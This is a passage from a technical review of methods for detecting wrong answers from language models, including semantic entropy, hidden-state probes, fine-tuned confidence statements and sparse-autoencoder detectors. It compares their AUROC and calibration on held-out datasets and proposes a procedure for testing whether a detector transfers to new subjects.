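The two papers differ on how well answer length flags wrong answers once the grading is sound. *The Illusion of Progress* claims that the mean and standard deviation of answer length can rival semantic entropy, but length came last under model judges in Santilli's comparison. Part of the difference may come from refusals, which *The Illusion of Progress* counts as hallucinations. In a test that asks for short answers, a refusal is often longer than an answer, so length could detect refusals without detecting any false statements. The standard deviation also requires several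 answers, so it may partly measure how much they disagree.

Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same model grades the answers and supplies the detector's score, it can make the same mistake in both, which makes the detector look better than it is. They recommend comparing any model judge with human labels before using it on a new task. Checking the errors that the detector scored most confidently is a good place to start. When Kamath's team examined 100 such errors on TriviaQA, 62% were acceptable answers that differed from the reference or included slightly more or less of the passage. On HotpotQA, 34% were acceptable.

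### A test procedure

Someone with a few graded datasets can check for all these problems before relying on a detector:

1. **Hold out a whole dataset.** Train on the other datasets and test on the one left out, then repeat with each dataset in turn. Splitting one dataset at random doesn't test transfer, because the training and test questions then share a format and source.
2. **Fix every choice in advance.** The layer, temperature, cutoff and any other settings should come only from the training datasets. This applies to untrained methods as well, as ReDeEP's results on Dolly show.
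3. **Run trivial baselines.** Score the same answers by their length, the length of the question, and the type of task. Then train a simple classifier on the question alone. A detector that can't beat these probably depends on the same cues.
4. **Measure each held-out dataset separately.** Report ECE and AUROC for each, and only then for a mixture in the proportions users are likely to send.
5. **Try the cheap repair.** Fit a two-parameter curve to a few hundred answers from the held-out dataset, and measure ECE again on the remaining answers.
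6. **Check the grader by hand.** Include some ordinary answers, some confident errors, and some right answers that the detector doubted.

If rescaling lowers ECE and AUROC is still high enough to be useful, the user can keep the detector and rescale it for each new subject. If AUROC is close to 0.5, the detector needs new inputs or new training.

The fewer answers a detector is tested on, the less certain its measured AUROC is. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.037, so the true value could easily be 0.63 or 0.77. With 500 of each, the standard error is 0.016. A small test is enough to show that a detector has fallen to chance, but telling apart two detectors whose AUROCs differ by 0.03 or 0.04 takes a thousand answers or more.

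Researchers can also test a detector by changing something that should affect its score and checking whether it does. Dubanowska and colleagues suggest checking that a truth detector responds correctly to negation. They cite Levinstein and Herrmann, who found that SAPLMA's accuracy fell to chance on negated sentences. A detector that scores "Canberra is the capital of Australia" high because it is true should score "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" low.

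### Fine-tuned confidence on new subjects

In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025, revised 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini to write a confidence between 0 and 1 after its answer. Training changed ECE and AUROC in different ways, so reporting them separately is particularly useful here.

They built the training targets from agreement among the model's own answers. For each question they drew ten answers and calculated the share $s$ that matched the most common one. They then graded the most common answers and found the accuracy $a(s)$ of all questions with the same level of agreement. The target confidence was

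$$\hat{c} = a(s) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small random number between −0.05 and 0.05. If eight answers in ten agree, and the model is right on only 35% of such questions, the target is about 0.35. The random number encourages the model to use more than a handful of values. With it, the model gave 81 different confidence values on TriviaQA. Without it, the model gave only 12, though ECE and AUROC barely changed.

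When the team trained models to report agreement $s$ directly, ECE on familiar subjects was between 0.23 and 0.40, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 when they used accuracy $a(s)$. AUROC was about the same. Agreement therefore provided the ranking, and the grades were needed only to convert agreement to accuracy, which corrected the scale.

Training on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, reduced ECE on new questions from that dataset from 0.75 to 0.04 and raised AUROC from 0.53 to 0.76. The starting ECE is so high partly because the team removed many questions on which all ten answers matched, from both the training and test sets, to get an even spread of agreement levels. An overconfident model with an ECE of 0.75 can have answered at most about a quarter of the remaining questions correctly. On ordinary GSM8K questions, there would have been much less miscalibration to correct.

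The researchers then trained the model on GSM8K, TriviaQA and MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions) and tested it on three benchmarks not used in training, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MetaMedQA (medical cases) and LegalBench (legal reasoning). In the table, "One task" means the model was trained only to state a confidence. "Both tasks" means it was also trained to pick which of two questions it is more likely to answer correctly.

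| New questions | AUROC before | AUROC, one task | AUROC, both tasks | ECE before | ECE, one task | ECE, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| MetaMedQA | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| LegalBench | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Training to state confidence improved the ranking on all three benchmarks but worsened calibration on TruthfulQA, probably because of the choice of training questions. The model learned from questions it often got wrong, where accuracy was low even when agreement was substantial. Each TruthfulQA question in this test has only two options, so accuracy may be much higher at the same level of agreement, and the trained model may be underconfident. If so, recalibrating with a few hundred graded answers would correct its stated confidence without losing the better ranking.

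Adding the comparison task raised AUROC by another 0.03 on average and lowered ECE by 0.04. Training on comparisons alone did not improve the stated confidence, so the two kinds of training seem to work together. But the combined model also received more training examples, which may explain part of its advantage. The combined training improved Llama-3.1-70B's stated confidence about as much, but made the model slightly worse at picking which of two questions was answered more consistently.

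Variety in the training questions also helped. When trained to compare questions from only one dataset, the model improved little or not at all on the other two, and sometimes got worse. When trained on all three, it improved on average across the new benchmarks.

An AUROC of 0.66 on legal questions is still low. A user who checked the least confident answers would find more errors than one who checked answers at random, but many wrong answers would have high confidence.

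### Trained and untrained methods on the same new questions

The studies above show that training can lose much of its value on new questions. Only a direct comparison would show whether an untrained method does better on them.

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, compared both kinds of method and a compromise between them, the semantic entropy probe. This is a linear classifier on a model's hidden states, trained to predict whether ten sampled answers would have high or low semantic entropy, so its training requires no graded answers. Once trained, it needs only the hidden state of a single answer.

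The team compared semantic entropy probes with probes trained to predict correctness, using Llama, Mistral and Phi models. When training and test questions came from the same dataset, the average difference in AUROC was less than 0.03 in either direction. On datasets absent from training, the semantic entropy probes scored 0.02 to 0.11 higher. The paper describes this second test inconsistently, once as training on three datasets and testing on the fourth, and once as training on one and testing on the other three.

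Kossen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the advantage. A model's hidden states may represent its uncertainty more directly than whether its answer matches an outside answer key, because uncertainty is a property of the model. And a probe trained on correctness can learn which subjects in the training set are hard, which doesn't help on questions about other subjects.

Semantic entropy, which the probes are trained to predict, can also vary with the type of question. One of the datasets, BioASQ, contains many yes-or-no biomedical questions, whose answers can have few different meanings and so tend to have low entropy. A probe could predict entropy there largely by recognizing yes-or-no questions. To test whether the probes did more than this, the team gave Llama-2-7B passages containing the answers to TriviaQA questions. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy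 fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates of uncertainty fell too, although the probe had not been trained with such passages.

On the new datasets, untrained methods that drew ten samples per question still did better than either kind of probe. This favors semantic entropy over a probe trained on other subjects, if the user has enough computing power to draw the samples. The semantic entropy probe approximates semantic entropy with less computation, and like PINOSE, it is likely to miss errors that the model repeats across samples.

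A more recent comparison had mixed results. In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on 1,440 examples from the benchmark HaluEval and tested them on 4,000 TriviaQA examples, all with Gemma-2-9B. Their own method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. It keeps the 100 features, out of 131,072, that do most to make a wrong answer more likely than the right one, and trains a logistic regression on them.

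| Method | Trained on HaluEval | AUROC, HaluEval | AUROC, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | No | 0.638 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | No | 0.628 | 0.719 |
| SAPLMA | Yes | 0.791 | 0.643 |
| HaloScope | Yes | 0.844 | 0.789 |
| HalluSAE | Yes | 0.929 | 0.804 |

All three trained methods lost accuracy on the new questions. SAPLMA had been far ahead of semantic entropy on HaluEval but fell behind it, while HaloScope and HalluSAE stayed ahead. Whether training was worthwhile therefore depended on the detector, even with the same model and the same change of dataset.

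Semantic entropy's score improved by 0.09 on TriviaQA, although the method had not changed. It works better on some datasets than others, so an untrained method also needs testing on the user's own subject. The comparison covers one model and one new dataset, and the researchers ran the rival methods themselves, so the ranking of the top two methods in particular needs confirmation.

In Tan's experiments, a probe trained on another dataset clearly beat semantic entropy only on repeated errors. A test set with many repeated errors will therefore favor trained methods.

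### Why the findings conflict

*The Illusion of Progress* describes trained probes as effective but often unable to generalize across domains, and cites the 2024 work of Orgad and colleagues among its examples. Dubanowska's results fit that description. The results of Xiao, Kapoor and Chen are more encouraging, and several differences between the experiments help explain why.

One difference between the studies is the range of training data. Dubanowska's classifiers learned from fewer than 3,000 responses per model, all from a single benchmark with three tasks. Kapoor's adapters learned from many more answers, drawn from 16 benchmarks, so they had less opportunity to rely on the quirks of one collection. The results of Kamath and Steyvers also suggest that variety helps. Kamath's experiment kept the number of examples fixed, so its result was not due to a larger training set.

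A detector's inputs also affect how well it works on new kinds of questions. Hidden states contain much information about a prompt's format and subject, and a simple classifier may use whichever part best separates the training examples. Kapoor's adapters, which could change the hidden states, worked better than the probe on a new question format. HalluSAE restricts its classifier to features linked to wrong answers, which may be why it lost less of its advantage than SAPLMA did.

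Out-of-distribution tests differ in how far the new questions are from the training questions. PINOSE, the probe trained on agreement, kept most of its accuracy when moved between sets of short factual questions whose answers had much the same form. The move from RAGTruth to SQuAD was a much harder test for a detector, because it changed the task, the length of the responses and the meaning of an error all at once.

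Some of the disagreement comes only from the choice of measure. For example, CALIBER's smaller model beat RLCR on new questions by ECE but not by AUROC. A score that combines several tasks can also look good when the detector barely works within any of them.

None of these experiments varies the subject, the answer format and the grader one at a time. A user can separate the first two by grading a few hundred answers on a new subject in the old format, then a few hundred on the same subject in the new format, with the same grader throughout. If AUROC falls only at the second step, training examples in the new format are likely to help more than further examples from the new subject.
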